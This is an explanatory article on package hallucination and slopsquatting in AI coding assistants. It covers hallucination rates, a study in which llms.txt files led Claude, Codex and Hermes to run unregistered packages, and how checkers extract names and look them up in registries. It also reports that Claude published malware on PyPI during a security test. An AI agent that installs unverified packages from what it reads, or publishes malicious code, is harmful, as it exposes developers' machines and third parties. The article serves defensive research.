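# Checking the packages an AI coding assistant proposes before they are installed

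## How a coding model's package suggestion becomes running code

AI coding assistants use large language models to write software on request. Nearly all modern software relies on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that people publish under a name and others install with a one-line command. So an assistant that answers a programming question usually writes new code and names the packages that the code needs.

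A coding model may suggest a package that doesn't exist, one that an attacker published after noticing that models keep suggesting the name, or a well-known one whose latest release somebody has tampered with. Installing a package often runs its author's code with the developer's own permissions, on a machine that may hold passwords, access keys and unpublished source code. A wrong package name is therefore a security problem, unlike a wrong variable name, which is usually just a bug. Developers and companies can add checks between the suggestion and the running code, and what a check can catch depends on when it runs.

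### From prompt to execution

Suppose a developer asks for a Python script that finds faces in photographs. A typical answer begins with the command `pip install opencv-python`, followed by a script containing the line `import cv2`. Both refer to the same image-processing library, which is installed under its package name, opencv-python, and used in code under its import name, cv2. The two names often match, but they don't have to. The model generates both the way it generates all text, as a likely continuation of what came before. Unless the surrounding tool adds a lookup, nothing checks the names against a list of existing packages.

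The command then goes to a package manager, the program that finds and installs packages. Python developers commonly use pip, and JavaScript developers use npm. The package manager sends the name to a registry, a public index of packages. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is also called npm. Publishing is easy by design. Anyone with an email address can do it, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*; PyPI holds about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. If nobody has published a package under the requested name, the registry returns an error and the installation stops. Otherwise, the package manager installs the package, regardless of who published it or whether it does what the developer wanted.

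Most packages need other packages. The packages a program lists are its direct dependencies, and the further packages those bring in are its transitive dependencies. The package manager fetches everything the first package requires, then everything those packages require, and so on until every requirement is met. One short command can therefore bring in dozens of packages that the model did not suggest and the developer did not ask for. Many projects record the exact version of every dependency in a lock file, usually with a checksum (a short fingerprint of the package's contents), so that the next installation fetches the same files.

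Code from these packages can run before anyone uses them. An npm package may carry an install script, which runs automatically during installation, and a Python package that arrives as source code can run its own build steps at the same stage. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, an analysis of self-spreading npm malware, reports that the malicious script started on `npm install`, without any program having to import the package. Without an install script, a package's code runs when a program first imports it. The command `npx` downloads a package and, after asking whether to proceed, runs it immediately.

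When an assistant suggests an install command in a chat window, a person has to copy it over and may stop at an odd package name. A coding agent, an assistant that runs commands itself, runs the install command, reads the output and continues working. Some settings make the agent ask for approval first, but a developer who approves commands all day is unlikely to study each one.

A bad dependency can enter this process as a name the model invented, a name the agent copied from something it read, a real package that carries malware, or a real package in a version with a known security flaw.

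### Names that models invent

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the relevant registry. On its own it does little harm, because the installation fails and someone corrects the name. But an attacker can register the invented name, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's package. Bar Lanyado of the security firm Lasso described this attack in 2023 and tested it with a harmless package. Aikido, another security firm, thinks Alibaba was lucky that he thought of it before an attacker did. In April 2025, Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, suggested calling the attack "slopsquatting".

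Slopsquatting, unlike the older trick of typosquatting, doesn't depend on a developer mistyping a package name. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the names of any nonexistent packages it suggests, and publishes malware under those names. When a developer later asks something similar and the model suggests the same name, the package manager finds the attacker's package instead of returning an error. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machine or to the company behind the model. Uploading packages is free, and Churilov puts the model fees for a sweep the size of his study at about $1,160.

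An attacker who registers a package name that a model invented benefits only if a model suggests that name again. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. At least 5.2% of the packages in the commercial models' samples and 21.7% of those in the open-source models' samples did not exist. The models invented 205,474 distinct names in total. When the team repeated its prompts, about 43% of the invented names recurred consistently. Only one model produced any given name in 81% of cases, a result that Churilov cites as the starting point for his own comparison.

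Churilov, an independent researcher, repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer models. He used the same 39,969 prompts and took one answer per prompt from each model, for a total of 199,840 answers. About half the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. In November 2026 he checked the names against the live registries. He counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it, and he excluded correct import names such as cv2 when he could match them to a real package.

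| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

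GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by the share of package mentions that are invented, but best by the other measure. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an empty answer contains no invented names. The share of mentions is more useful for a developer who does get code.

Commercial models invent package names about as often as they did in 2024, when the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The one open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer has a noticeably higher rate than the commercial models, but Churilov expects that smaller open models may still produce rates like those of 2024. Across all five models, invented names made up 4.79% and 5.44% of package mentions for the two sets of model-written prompts, compared with 2.28% and 3.10% for the two Stack Overflow sets.

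These percentages have errors in both directions. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower the rates. Churilov's extraction also misses some forms of install command. But he still counts some unusual import names as invented, which raises the rates. The larger limitation is that he tested models on their own. An agent that searches the web or queries a registry before it answers might do much better.

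His most useful finding for an attacker is that all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. By his counts, these make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker who registered a short list of names could reach a good part of those mentions, across the customers of four AI companies. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Outsiders cannot publish under four of the npm names, because those names use a prefix that belongs to an organization. The security firm Socket judged the other 12 open to registration. The number of PyPI names open to registration is unknown, because PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spellings as equivalent, and it has not yet assessed the corrected list.

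### Names that agents copy

The invented name can come from a model other than the one the developer is using. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, describes a name that spread by copying. He was searching npm and the code-sharing site GitHub for `npx` commands that point to packages nobody ever published, and he repeatedly found react-codeshift. The name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code automatically. He traced it to a single change to a public repository on October 17, 2025, which added 47 model-written "agent skills" with no apparent human review. Skills are text files with instructions for an agent on how to carry out a certain kind of task. At least two of the 47 included instructions to run react-codeshift.

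By January 2026 the command appeared in 237 repositories. Most were forks, or copies of the original project. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. On January 14 Eriksen registered the name with an empty package and tracked its downloads. An unused name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one got about 74, followed by one to four a day over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. He may well be right, but download counts don't show who downloaded a package, and a few curious people could produce the same numbers. Nobody was harmed, and the package is now a safe placeholder.

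Better evidence that agents install what they read came in August 2026, from a study of llms.txt files. Many websites now publish such a file, which, as Common Crawl explains, gives a language model a small, curated map of the site so that it does not have to work through the pages. Software vendors' files often include installation commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes an Israeli startup's scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The startup found 8,265 llms.txt and longer companion files. On 120 sites, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes of these unregistered references: human error, renamed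 or abandoned packages, faulty copying, and documentation that a model had hallucinated.

The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also reported which processes had started the installation. These records showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved, whereas Eriksen had to infer the presence of agents from a download count.

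How readily an agent does this seems to vary by model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the startup as Pandex and describes a test in which the researchers asked agents to build and run a project with a vendor's documentation and development kit. The request did not mention llms.txt or contain a link. Two OpenAI models, which the article calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol, ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The article does not give the number of runs, and its count of files is slightly higher than Schneier's (8,565), so the percentages are a rough indication at best.

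Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that 97% of the llms.txt files on the domains it studied received no requests in May 2026. But Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ranked second among the named AI tools that did fetch such files, and a coding agent can act on an install command it reads.

The agents in this study correctly copied the package name from the vendor's own file. This matters for the design of checks because even a model that never hallucinated could have installed the package. Better models alone therefore do not prevent this kind of installation.

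### Packages that exist and are still a bad choice

Attackers also put malware into packages that people already trust. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package* (2025) records one case from a wave of attacks that began on November 24, 2025. After attackers took over an npm account, an existing package contained code that ran before installation finished and searched for login credentials. The malware that Phoenix Security analyzed got into 170 npm packages, one of which has 1.3 million downloads a week. If a model recommended one of those packages on the day of the attack, the name was correct and the package had existed for a long time, so a check for existence would have let it through.

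Other packages are malicious from the start. Their publishers often create lookalike packages, whose names suggest a better-known project. A model can propose one if its name is close enough to what the task calls for.

A vulnerable version is a release of a genuine package, from honest maintainers, that contains a flaw somebody has since found and published. Models are prone to recommending such versions because their training data end at some date, and maintainers may have since replaced the version that was current then. Installing a vulnerable version does not immediately give anyone control, but it leaves a flaw in the program that an attacker could exploit later. The remedy is usually a newer version of the same package, so a check should not reject the package by name alone.

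### What is known about real attacks

There is little evidence about slopsquatting in the wild, and the best-known recent case may not be an example of it. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a Russian account of the llms.txt study, reports that a file on the website of Clerk, a company that sells login software, contained an instruction for agents to run clerk-next-fix-auth-protection through `npx`. No npm package had that name until an unknown person registered it and uploaded malware. Clerk fixed the problem after the researchers warned it. The company said that agents were safe if they had installed the command from its own package, @clerk/eslint-plugin, but that others could have received the malware. This suggests that the command was real and the file didn't name the package it came from, which would be a documentation error rather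 than a hallucination. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that it is unknown whether the malware infected anyone.

Churilov also reports that somebody published malware under one of the invented names after his test, when only about 1% of those names had any package, and that models still suggest at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware. It is unclear from the records whether the publishers got any of these names from a model. The same is true of PhantomRaven, a 2025 npm malware campaign that used some names of the sort models produce. Sophos describes a case with no human attacker, in which Claude, during a security test, published malware on the real PyPI under an unregistered name that a document mentioned, and 15 outside systems downloaded it.

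There is good evidence that models repeat invented names, that agents install packages they have not verified, and that people publish malware under unclaimed names. None of these cases shows the whole sequence, in which an attacker collects names from a model and a victim installs one because a model suggested it. Such a victim might be hard to recognize. As Xakep notes, the security software on a company's computers records only that a trusted agent started pip or npm, which then downloaded from a trusted registry. An investigator who found the malware later would have to work out where the name came from.

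### Where a check can act

A check can happen at five points between the prompt and the finished product. Later checks can generally use more information, but more code may already have run by then.

| Point | What a check can inspect | What may already have run |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | The package name while the model is writing it | Nothing |
| On the finished response | All imports and install commands in the answer | Nothing |
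| At the install command | The exact names on their way to the package manager | Nothing from those packages |
| At the registry connection | Every download, including transitive dependencies | Nothing from a package that the check refuses |
| Before merging | The complete change to the project, with its lock file | Install scripts and the program itself, on the developer's machine |

Checking the finished response suits a chat assistant, where a person reads the answer before acting on it. An agent may not pause for that review. It can copy a package name from a file in the middle of a task and start the installation seconds later, so the install command is often the last chance to stop a package before the package manager runs. However, the command shows only the packages it names, and their transitive dependencies become visible when the package manager contacts the registry.

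Merging adds a change to the code that the whole team shares. A check at that stage can use the full lock file and can keep a bad package from reaching colleagues and customers. It does not protect the machine the agent was working on, because any install script already ran there when the agent issued the install command.

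## Finding the package names in what the model wrote

Before a program can look up the packages proposed in a finished response, it has to pick out their names from install commands, import statements and sometimes ordinary sentences. Mistakes in this step, called extraction, can trigger more warnings than the package names the model invents.

### The steps on a short example

Suppose a developer asks for a script that displays the photographs listed in a settings file. The model answers with one sentence of prose, "Install these packages, then import the photos with the script below". The command `pip install opencv-python pyyaml matplotlib` follows in one code block and the script in another. The script begins like this:

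```python
import os
import yaml
import cv2 as cv
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
```

The extractor first separates the code from the prose. Chat models usually write in Markdown, a text format that puts a line of three backticks before and after each block of code, so the extractor can keep only what lies between those lines.

It then parses the Python block into a syntax tree, the structured form of a program that Python builds before running it. The tree stores each module's name separately from the nickname that follows `as`, so `cv` and `plt` are left out. Install commands are simpler. Extractors usually find `pip install` by matching a text pattern, then take the names after it and strip options such as `--upgrade` and version limits such as `==2.0`.

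Next, the extractor drops the modules of the standard library, which come with Python and need no installation. That removes os. It shortens matplotlib.pyplot to its top-level name, matplotlib, because pyplot is only one part of that package. Finally it consults an alias table, a list that pairs import names with package names, and replaces cv2 with opencv-python and yaml with PyYAML. (PyPI ignores capital letters, so PyYAML and pyyaml are the same name.)

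A naive extractor might search the whole response for `import` and `pip install` and collect every word that follows on the same line.

| Part of the response | Naive pattern | Step-by-step extraction |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence of prose | the, photos, with, script, below | nothing |
| `pip install` command | opencv-python, pyyaml, matplotlib | opencv-python, pyyaml, matplotlib |
| `import os` | os | nothing |
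| `import yaml` | yaml | PyYAML |
| `import cv2 as cv` | cv2, as, cv | opencv-python |
| `import matplotlib.pyplot as plt` | matplotlib.pyplot, as, plt | matplotlib |

The answer needs three packages, but the naive pattern extracts 15 names. If one of the 12 extra names is not in the registry, the check reports a hallucination even though the model made no mistake. If the name is in the registry, the check may approve a package the script does not need.

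### What bad extraction did to one agent

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding agent that checks its own package names, and early versions of the agent made most of these errors. They wrote 300 one-line Python requests by hand. About 140 were ordinary tasks, about 55 called for obscure libraries, and 105 were meant to make the model invent something. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, writes the first answer. The agent extracts the package names, looks each one up on PyPI, and passes those that exist to a classifier that checks whether they look genuine. If either test flags a name, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the agent sends the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

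The first version of the extractor ran a broken pattern over the whole response, and the first model gave up on 55 of 70 prompts (79%). The extractor had mistaken aliases such as `np` and `pd`, the submodule `nn` from the line `from torch import nn`, and words in the prose such as "github" for package names. The next version used a syntax tree and applied patterns only to code blocks, and the figure fell to 33 of 58 (57%). The version after that added a 24-entry alias table, and the model gave up on 18 of 60 prompts (30%), then on 86 of the full 300 (28.7%).

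The prompt sets overlapped only partly, so these percentages are not directly comparable. The last version also changed scikit-learn, the library that runs the classifier, to a release that matched the saved classifier files. In the 300-prompt run, the alias table made 29 substitutions, covering four distinct pairs of names. It can have changed the result for at most 29 prompts, which would explain about 10 points of the 28-point drop from 57% to 28.7%. The scikit-learn change or the different prompts probably account for much of the rest.

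A good part of the 79% came from the extractor misreading correct code. Raj and Sahu call the figure "unmitigated" in their conclusion, which makes it sound like the model's own error rate.

Some mistakes in extracting package names are hard to anticipate. In the tool's user study, a participant typed "Install requests, flask and pandas." The tool reported "and" as a hallucinated package and treated "pandas." as a different name from "pandas" because of the full stop. The rewrite that followed fixed more than thirty similar problems.

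### How extraction errors inflate published rates

Researchers who measure hallucination rates use the same steps, and the same errors affect their results. For example, PyPI has no entry for standard library modules such as os and math, so a check against PyPI alone counts them as hallucinations. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this error in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked eight small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to list useful packages for 4,000 tasks in four languages, including 1,000 in Python.

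With the models' ordinary settings, the Python rate was 24.7% when the team accepted standard-library names and 32.3% when it did not. Across the eight ways of generating the lists, rejecting those names added between 2.8 and 9.4 percentage points in Python and at most 2.5 in Ruby. It also changed how the methods ranked. Having a model revise its own list gave about the same rate as always taking the most probable next word (19.0% and 19.3%) when the team accepted the names, but appeared a percentage point worse when it did not.

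These models listed packages, however, whereas a model writing a program can correctly import os. The effect on generated code could therefore be larger or smaller. Churilov had five newer models write code, compared his candidate names with the standard-library lists for Python 3.10 to 3.13, and found none to remove.

The first three versions of his study treated import names such as cv2 as package names. When he corrected this and other errors in November 2026, every model's hallucination rate fell by about a fifth. Import names were the largest cause of the drop for each model, accounting for 144 to 207 mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of hallucinated mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model wrote the name, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a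 name.

All these false hallucinations, 906 mentions across the five models, came from only 54 distinct import names. The same few libraries recur, so even a short alias table removes many errors. Churilov used a longer table of about 1,157 import names, taken from the tool pipreqs.

On everyday tasks, nearly all the names that seem to be hallucinated may be real import names that differ from their package names. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) had six models write 1,134 Python programs for tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems that rely on well-known libraries. Only two imported names, dateutil and cv2, were missing from PyPI, and each appeared 12 times. Both are correct import names, for the packages python-dateutil and opencv-python. Once a 15-entry table matched import names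 to package names, no hallucinations remained. Without the table, a checker would have raised 24 false alarms on these programs and no true ones.

### When to consult the alias table

An alias table can also let a malicious package pass the check. Suppose an attacker registers a package called cv2. If the checker consults its alias table first, it converts cv2 to opencv-python, finds a well-known project and approves it. If the developer then runs `pip install cv2`, pip downloads the attacker's package, which the checker never examined.

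Raj and Sahu avoid this by consulting the table only after checking that the extracted name does not exist on PyPI. Nobody can install a package under that name at that moment, so the translation cannot hide a malicious one. If cv2 does exist, the agent examines that package instead of translating the name. A translated name must pass the same registry lookup and classifier as any other name.

The rule also produces false alarms. Programs import the image library Pillow as PIL, but PyPI has a separate package called pil. Because pil exists, the agent never looked the name up in its table, and the classifier flagged it 36 times. The import names faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage also belong to well-known projects but match the names of other packages on PyPI. Together the six names account for 54 of the agent's 90 flags on existing packages. Raj and Sahu present these flags as lookalike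 packages that the models recommended. Some may be, but their results don't separate import statements from install commands, and `import PIL` is correct code.

A checker can avoid some of these alarms by recording where it found each name. Churilov translates a name if it occurs only in import statements and the table maps it to an existing package. If the name occurs in an install command, he leaves it alone, because the package manager will fetch whatever package has exactly that name. The same distinction makes sense for standard library modules, since `import json` needs no package but `pip install json` requests a package called `json` from the registry.

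Coding agents make this distinction less reliable because they can later turn an import into an install command. An agent that runs a script and finds that the module cv2 is missing may try `pip install cv2`. A checker that has approved the import as opencv-python should pass that name to whatever installs the package, or check the install command separately.

A wrong entry in the table is a security fault as well as a nuisance. If the table pairs an import name with the wrong package, the checker recommends that package to a developer whose code was correct. The recommended package may belong to an attacker, who either controlled it already or registered its name because nobody else had. Raj and Sahu forbid speculative entries in their file for this reason, although the shorter file leaves more correct imports flagged. A long table is less risky in a study like Churilov's, where it only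 determines what to count and nobody installs the result.

Some import names match more than one package. The module faiss can come from faiss-cpu or faiss-gpu, depending on the developer's hardware. A checker that keeps only the top-level part of an import name can also look up the wrong package. The package azure-mgmt-search provides the module azure.mgmt.search, but many packages share the prefix azure, so azure alone doesn't identify the right one.

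### Import names in Python's package metadata

For most of their history, Python's packaging rules gave publishers no standard place to declare import names, so tools had to guess them or download packages and inspect their files. In *PEP 794*, a formal proposal to change Python's standards, Cannon (2025) argued that this was wasteful because everyone repeated the same calculation, and that the results were not always accurate.

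In September 2025, version 2.5 of core metadata, the standard description that accompanies a Python package, officially added a field called Import-Name. For example, scikit-learn can use it to declare that it provides sklearn. Another new field, Import-Namespace, covers prefixes that several packages share. A registry can publish these fields separately from the package, so a checker would not have to download the package to read them.

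Both fields are optional. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications*, a package that omits Import-Name provides no information about its import names. A tool that needs an answer may assume that they match the package name, with underscores in place of hyphens. This is right for most packages, but not all. In the forum discussion of *PEP 794*, the reviewer who approved the proposal pointed out that a tool would wrongly guess flufl_enum for the package flufl.enum.

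Publishers also need tools that write the new fields, and those have been slow to arrive. NewReleases' *pypi pyproject-metadata 0.10.0* announced support in one library that such tools build on, but said that other packages did not support the fields yet. A proposal by edgarrmondragon (2026) to add them to Hatch, a program for building Python packages, was still a draft in February. PyPI at first rejected uploads that used the new metadata version. So a checker still needs an alias table, at least for older packages and for those that leave the field empty.

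Wider adoption would not make the field safe to rely on, because publishers fill it in themselves. An attacker can publish a package and declare that it provides cv2, so a tool that searches the field for cv2 would find the attacker's package alongside the real one. Cannon warns that tools should treat the information as possibly inaccurate or malicious. He also sees a use for false claims, since an unknown package that declares the same import names as a very popular one deserves a closer look. According to the Python Packaging User Guide, installers should stop with an error when two packages about to be installed both claim exclusive use of the same import name. This check could expose a conflict between the real package and an imitation, but only if someone tries to install both.

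### Names that extractors leave out

Extractors also miss names, and in a live check nobody examines the packages they miss. Churilov's extractor reads only the first name after `pip install`. In the example above, it would take opencv-python from the command and skip the other two, though the import statements would still reveal them. The extractor also does not read requirements files, which list a Python project's dependencies, or commands for other package managers such as uv, Poetry, Yarn and pnpm. An extractor that looks only for `npm install` would also miss Eriksen's `npx react-codeshift` command.

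Limiting the search to code blocks has a similar drawback. It stopped Raj and Sahu's agent from reporting ordinary words as package names, but the agent now ignores an install command that the model writes in a sentence. Churilov accepts `pip install` anywhere in a response but `npm install` only inside code blocks.

Package names extracted from JavaScript need more cleaning than those from Python. JavaScript import statements often point to a file in the same project or use a shorthand for a folder, and neither is a package. Churilov discarded 383 of his 1,146 npm candidates (a third) as this or similar noise, compared with 313 of 2,299 for PyPI. He also kept the organization's prefix in npm names such as @clerk/eslint-plugin, because the part after the slash is not the package's full name.

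Dynamic imports are harder to handle. A Python program can call `importlib.import_module(name)`, where `name` is text the program reads from a file or builds while it runs. The syntax tree contains the call but may not contain the module's name. Code can also need a package that it never imports. For instance, the data library pandas uses the package openpyxl to read Excel files, so a script that loads a spreadsheet with pandas can fail because openpyxl is missing, even if the script never mentions it.

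## Asking the registry whether the package exists

A checker can look up each package name in the registry to see whether it exists. This is the usual advice against slopsquatting, and it catches most invented names because nobody has published anything under them. At install time, though, a live lookup blocks only names that the package manager would fail to find anyway. The lookup is more useful earlier, when it can keep an invented name out of a saved script or an agent's instruction file. A name left in such a file can do harm once someone registers it, which may happen months later.

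### The lookup

The checker first converts the name to the registry's standard form. For PyPI, this means lowercasing the name and replacing every run of dots, hyphens and underscores with one hyphen, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* specifies. Friendly_Bard, friendly.bard and friendly--bard all become friendly-bard. On npm, the same rule can lead to the wrong package. New npm names can't contain capitals, but older ones still do, and npm's *New Package Moniker rules* gives JSONStream and jsonstream as an example of two different packages.

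The checker then requests the package's record. A status code of 200 means that the registry has a record of the name, and 404 means that it has none. If the request has any other result, such as a server error or a timeout, the checker should record the name as unknown. Treating a timeout as a 404 would make it report hallucinations whenever the network fails, while treating it as a 200 would make it approve names it could not look up.

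Churilov used a stricter version of this procedure when he rechecked his candidate names. He queried PyPI through two of its own interfaces, and npm through its own records and deps.dev, a separate package database. He called a name absent only if both methods returned 404 in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, he marked the name unknown. The two rounds took 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each server, and none hit a rate limit or a server error. Even so, 21 of the 2,464 names remained unknown for other reasons, such as a removed package whose creation date was no longer available. A coding tool can't wait 12 hours for a second round, but it can keep "unknown" as a possible result and try a second method.

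### Live queries and stored lists

A tool can also download the registry's full list of names and search it locally. According to PyPI's *Index API*, one request returns every registered project.

| | Live query | Stored list |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Minutes old at most, in normal operation | As old as the last download |
| Speed | One network request per name | Almost immediate |
| Privacy | The registry receives every name | The registry sees only the download |
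| Failure | Sometimes no usable answer | Always an answer, possibly an outdated one |

An old list can miss packages that exist. Churilov's earlier versions relied on lists from 2025. When he rechecked 2,464 names, he found that 161 (6.5%) belonged to packages that already existed when the models suggested them in April 2026. An old list also still approves packages that the registry has since removed for malware.

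Live answers can be slightly out of date too. PyPI's *Introduction* explains that its delivery network stores copies of recent replies. According to a reply in the forum thread *Getting full list of published packages from pypi.org*, the full list can be about ten minutes behind, while a new package's own page appears almost at once.

Looking up a name in the public registry can reveal a company's internal package name to an outside organization. Public package names are less of a privacy concern, because a developer who installs the package sends its name to the registry anyway. A tool could search a stored list first and query the registry only for names missing from it. This reduces traffic and fixes most of the problems with old lists, but the tool would still send internal names unless the company adds its own packages to the stored list.

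### Correct code that fails the lookup

Some valid imports have no package of their own. Programs written with Ember, a framework for web applications, import modules such as @ember/service. These modules come inside the ember-source package, so a lookup of @ember/service returns 404. Four such Ember names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of npm names that all five of Churilov's models produced. He counts them as hallucinations. That is right for an install command, which would fail, but wrong for an import, so his JavaScript rates may be somewhat too high.

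Private packages cause the same false alarm. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) searched the records of 135 sessions with his coding agents in August 2026 and found 121 install commands, which named 34 different packages. Only argos-mcp was missing from npm and PyPI. He had written that tool himself and linked it on his own machine without publishing it, so the check's only alarm that month was false. This sample from one developer is far too small to give a rate.

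A checker can avoid many of these alarms by querying the registry that the project uses, which for a company may be a private one. This also reduces the risk of mistaking an outsider's package for the company's own. If an outsider has published a package on PyPI under the name of a company's internal package, a PyPI lookup for that name returns 200.

### Names that pass and shouldn't

A 200 response shows only that somebody has registered the name. The first version of Schipper's search script wrongly extracted three ordinary words from his agents' prose as package names, and all three passed the lookup. "Installation" is a real package, last updated in 2022. "Both" has a single version, 0.0.0, and its description is an error message. "Binaries" has no published versions. A model can also name a working package that doesn't do what is needed, such as tabula, which formats text tables and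 does not read PDFs.

Some existing names are placeholders. After npm removes a malicious package, it may publish an empty one under the same name to protect anyone who still tries to install it, according to the description of npm's *security-holder*. These placeholders usually have the version number 0.0.1-security, so a checker can recognize them and warn that the suggestion was bad. But this version number doesn't prove that a package was malicious. Socket reports that a bug in npm's tools added such versions to several packages with one-character names, and Socket found no public evidence that anyone had compromised them.

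Other placeholders are less permanent. In the notice on its *Security holding package*, npm says that another package once used the name, and it offers the name to anyone who writes in to ask for it. Defenders also claim names, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports another case on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, where a security engineer had registered arangodb and used its description to scold readers for not checking whether ChatGPT had named a real package.

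An attacker's package also returns 200. How much this weakens the check depends on how often someone registers the names that models invent.

### How often someone takes an invented name

So far, people seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent. The five models Churilov tested produced 2,282 names that did not exist at the time. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of them (1.1%), 22 on PyPI and three on npm. One of the npm packages had contained malware, and npm had already replaced it with a placeholder. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22, and some of their publishers may have been researchers or developers who liked the name.

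Only one of the 104 names that all five models invented was registered, and its package was empty. These names should be the most attractive to an attacker, so few attackers seem to have been collecting names from these models during that period. Of the other 2,178 names, 24 were registered, after a median of 89 days and a range of 13 to 153 days. An invented name can therefore remain in a project for months before it becomes dangerous, and a lookup on the day the model wrote it would have shown that the package did not exist.

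Churilov could also test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, because he had accidentally published some. On April 30, 2026, one day after he disclosed his list privately to PyPI's security team and Socket, he uploaded it to a public repository, where it stayed until November. He compared the published names with unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and by how often they occurred. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, while two of the 101 unpublished ones had.

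He found no detectable effect, but with so few names, the test could reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since its archived copy had 20 downloads. The result is some reassurance for researchers who leak a list by mistake, but it doesn't show that publishing one prominently would be safe.

The models also suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. An existence check would find the npm names, which now belong to placeholders and return 200, but not the PyPI names, whose packages are gone. Churilov found these cases by also searching OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages. A checker could do the same and warn about any name with a malware record, whether or not the name exists today.

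### Accepting only packages older than the model

Krishna and colleagues propose a stricter list, containing only packages published before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The checker flags everything else. A model can learn about a package from its training data only if the package existed when those data were collected, so if it suggests one that was first published later, it probably guessed the name. In their own tests, when a model's developer did not disclose the cutoff, the team counted a package as too new if it first appeared less than 90 days before the model's release, or later.

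| Suggested name | Live lookup | Training-cutoff list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, still unregistered | Refuses | Refuses |
| Invented, registered by an attacker after the cutoff | Accepts | Refuses |
| Invented, registered by an attacker before the cutoff | Accepts | Accepts |
| Established package with malware in its latest version | Accepts | Accepts |
| Genuine package published after the cutoff | Accepts | Refuses |
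| Private package, or a module inside another package | Refuses | Refuses |

The list's advantage is in the second row, which covers the most likely form of slopsquatting. It would have blocked all 25 names that people registered after Churilov's test. It would also block a newly registered name that an agent copied from a document, because where the agent found the name doesn't affect its publication date.

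But the protection weakens when a newer model is released. Eriksen registered react-codeshift in January 2026, so the list for a model trained on data up to 2025 excludes it. The list for a model with a later cutoff would include it, along with any malicious package still undetected by then. A tool could keep using the older date, but it would refuse more and more genuine packages.

PyPI (2025) reports more than 130,000 new projects in 2025. For a model whose training data ended in December 2024, the list would exclude all of them and everything published in 2026. The 2025 projects alone equal about 15% of the names on PyPI in July 2026. Most new projects have few users, so the share of suggestions refused would be much smaller than 15%, but Krishna and colleagues did not measure it.

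An agent that reads current documentation would run into these refusals more often than a model answering from memory. It can find a package released last month and copy its name correctly, and the list will still flag it. Asking the developer about a flagged package therefore works better than blocking it automatically, at least for agents with web access.

The tool must also know which model it is using, because otherwise it might apply the wrong cutoff. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name that DeepSeek can assign to any version, and some replies during the same period identified a different model.

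### What registries already refuse

Registries prevent some slopsquatting by blocking certain names. PyPI applies its normalization rule to new projects, so nobody can publish friendly_bard once friendly-bard exists. It reserves the names of Python's standard library modules, so an attacker can't claim the `json` in `pip install json`. It also keeps a list of prohibited names. A participant in the forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI* points out that these look like any other missing package from the outside. A 404 therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could register the name.

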